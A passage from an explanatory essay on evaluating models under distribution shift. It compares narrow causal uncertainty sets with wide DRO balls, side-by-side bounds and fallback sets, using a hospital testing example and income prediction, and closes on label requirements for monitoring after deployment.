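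Leest and colleagues' remedy uses logs from the data pipeline, such as a flag for each failed link. It reproduces the known faults in old, labelled data and then reweights for changes in the population. On twelve datasets from Gardner and colleagues' benchmark, with simulated missing data, its average error in estimating F1 was 0.026, compared with 0.040 for importance weighting and 0.048 for assuming no change. With four faults at once, the estimates improved as the method had information about more of them. These later experiments never gave the method a wrong diagnosis, so they don't show how much harm one would do.

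Unlike pipeline faults, many changes leave no logs. Butler and colleagues point out that P(Y | X) can change because a causal mechanism changed, because a hidden common cause became more or less frequent, or because different people now enter the records. All three can look identical in the data, but they need different remedies.

### Why unlabelled inputs can't settle the question

Inputs from the new hospital are usually available long before the diagnoses, but they are not enough to check the restriction. Unlabelled data can reveal only P(X), and any P(Y | X) is compatible with it.

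Suppose the new hospital reports that 61.5% of its patients have no test, up from 50%. Under covariate shift, the diagnostic model's loss would fall slightly, from 0.3485 to 0.341. The share without a test would also be 61.5% if the hospital tested only half of its sick patients, but the loss would then be 0.4175. With no assumption about who is sick, the overall loss could be anywhere from 0.177 to 0.785, provided the loss within each of the four groups stays the same.

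The distribution of inputs may not change at all. A hospital that tests half of its sick patients and half of its healthy ones tests 50% of patients overall, the same share as the home hospital. An alarm based on test orders would not go off while the loss rose to 0.475.

Unlabelled data becomes more useful if the user assumes that something else stays fixed. For example, if the testing rates among the sick and the healthy never change, the user can work out the disease rate from the overall testing rate. But the unlabelled data can't show that those two rates stay fixed, so the user needs another reason to believe it.

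### The case for narrow sets

Thams and colleagues argue that each distribution in an uncertainty set should be realistic and have a causal interpretation. A developer can then act on the worst case, and has reason for concern if a model's worst-case bound is unacceptable.

Generic balls often lack this property on real data. The lecture slides *Language for Distribution Shifts* (2025) describe the worst case of a chi-squared ball as too conservative for income prediction, compared with real target populations. Namkoong also trained tree ensembles on the worst-case distribution from a KL ball for the insurance task. This improved performance in the worst of 50 states, as DRO is meant to do, but overall performance fell a lot. In his wider comparison, DRO was unreliable even for the worst state.

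A generic ball isn't necessarily safer either, because its radius is also limited. Ruling out impossible changes can let the user allow larger possible ones. For example, a total variation ball of radius 0.1 around the joint distribution gives the diagnostic model a worst-case loss of 0.4285, but it leaves out the hospital that tests half of its sick patients, which is 0.115 away. A set of radius 0.115 that allows only testing rates to change includes that hospital and gives a lower worst-case loss, 0.4175.

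### The case for wide sets

The argument for wide sets depends on the missing variables that Liu and colleagues suspect. Their income model used nine inputs. When they compared labelled data from California and Puerto Rico, the relation between inputs and income differed most for college-educated people in jobs such as management, business and education. They guessed that English proficiency mattered. After they added it from the census database, XGBoost's fall in accuracy shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1.

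An expert who drew a causal graph of the original nine inputs would have had no node for language. The researchers discovered that language was missing only because they already had labels from Puerto Rico. What they learned there didn't carry over to the move from California to South Dakota, where adding language as an input made no significant difference.

However, a wide set doesn't add information about which place the data comes from. If the same inputs imply different incomes in two places, a single model may have to do worse in one to do better in the other, and DRO can only choose a compromise between them. For Puerto Rico, labelled data was more useful. Adding 250 people from the problem region of the inputs improved accuracy more than adding 250 chosen at random.

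The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether experts can name the mechanisms that will change. They have a good chance when the change is a planned policy, such as a new rule for ordering tests, but much less when a model moves to a place they know little about. The consequences of a mistake also matter, since a set that is too wide may lead a hospital to reject a useful model, and one that is too narrow may lead it to deploy a harmful one.

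### Reporting several sets side by side

Reporting a separate bound for each restriction, as with disputed causal graphs, shows how much the bound depends on the disputed assumption, but it doesn't protect against two changes at once.

Suppose one expert says that the disease rate may rise to 60%, and another says that clinicians may test as few as half of the sick. Considered separately, these shifts bound the loss at 0.3712 and 0.4175. A hospital where both happen has a loss of 0.454, above both bounds. Butler and colleagues say that such combined changes are more common than not in healthcare. The evaluator should therefore add a row for the combination, even if neither expert proposed it.

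Side-by-side bounds are most useful when they lead to the same decision. If a model passes under every uncertainty set, the dispute over which set is right doesn't affect the decision. If it passes under only one, the report should state which assumption that result depends on.

### Adding a wider fallback set

Another compromise is to keep the expert's set but let a small share ε of patients break its rules in any way. With a highest loss of 0.9, the bound for someone who expects only the disease rate to change becomes

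$$(1-\varepsilon)\times 0.3712+\varepsilon\times 0.9$$

With ε = 5%, the bound is 0.398, so DRO still selects the original model over the rival, whose loss is always 0.4. It switches to the rival at about ε = 5.4%, which gives the user a rough measure of how wrong the expert can be without changing the decision.

Covering the hospital that tests half of its sick patients requires an ε of almost 16%, which raises the bound to 0.455. A joint ball of radius 0.115 covers that hospital and the expert's whole original set, and its bound is only 0.4405. A fallback is good for small violations, but an ordinary ball may be better for large ones. If the loss has no upper limit, the fallback also needs a safeguard like that of Chen and colleagues to keep the bound finite.

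A more targeted fallback limits how strongly unrecorded variables can affect the outcome. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) turns such a limit into a bound on a language model's worst-case performance. It reports that training with these bounds gave better results on real shifted data than standard adjustments did. Users can estimate the strength of the unrecorded variables once they have labels from the new population, but until then they have to assume a value.

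### Monitoring after deployment

Monitoring can catch a wrong restriction, but usually only after the model has affected people. In Leest and colleagues' streaming example, labels arrived after 37 days. Their method missed a sharp drop in performance in week 8 of a twelve-week simulation, when the share of users leaving almost doubled. The drop came from the real data, not from the faults the researchers had added.

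Users who want separate guarantees for many groups also need many more labels. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that act only when confident. Suppose such a model has a true error rate of 5%, and its developer wants to certify that the rate is below 10%. For an 80% chance of success with one group, the developer needs 179 labelled cases on which the model acted. With fifty groups, each needs 450, or 13,407 if the true error rate is 9%. The certificate applies only to the distribution that supplied those cases, so a later shift can invalidate it.

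An explicit restriction reduces the number of patients needed for monitoring because the evaluator knows which assumption to check. Suppose the evaluator assumed that only the disease rate could change, but the model is used at the hospital that tests half of its sick patients. If each group's loss is constant, the evaluator needs about 300 labelled patients for an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the loss is above 0.3712. Showing that clinicians test fewer than 73% of the sick takes about 25 sick patients, or about 50 patients in all.

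Those patients must include people whom clinicians chose not to test. If the hospital diagnoses only patients it tests, every known sick patient will have been tested, and the testing rate among the sick will look like 100%. The hospital would have to test a random sample of the untested patients to find out whether the expert was right.
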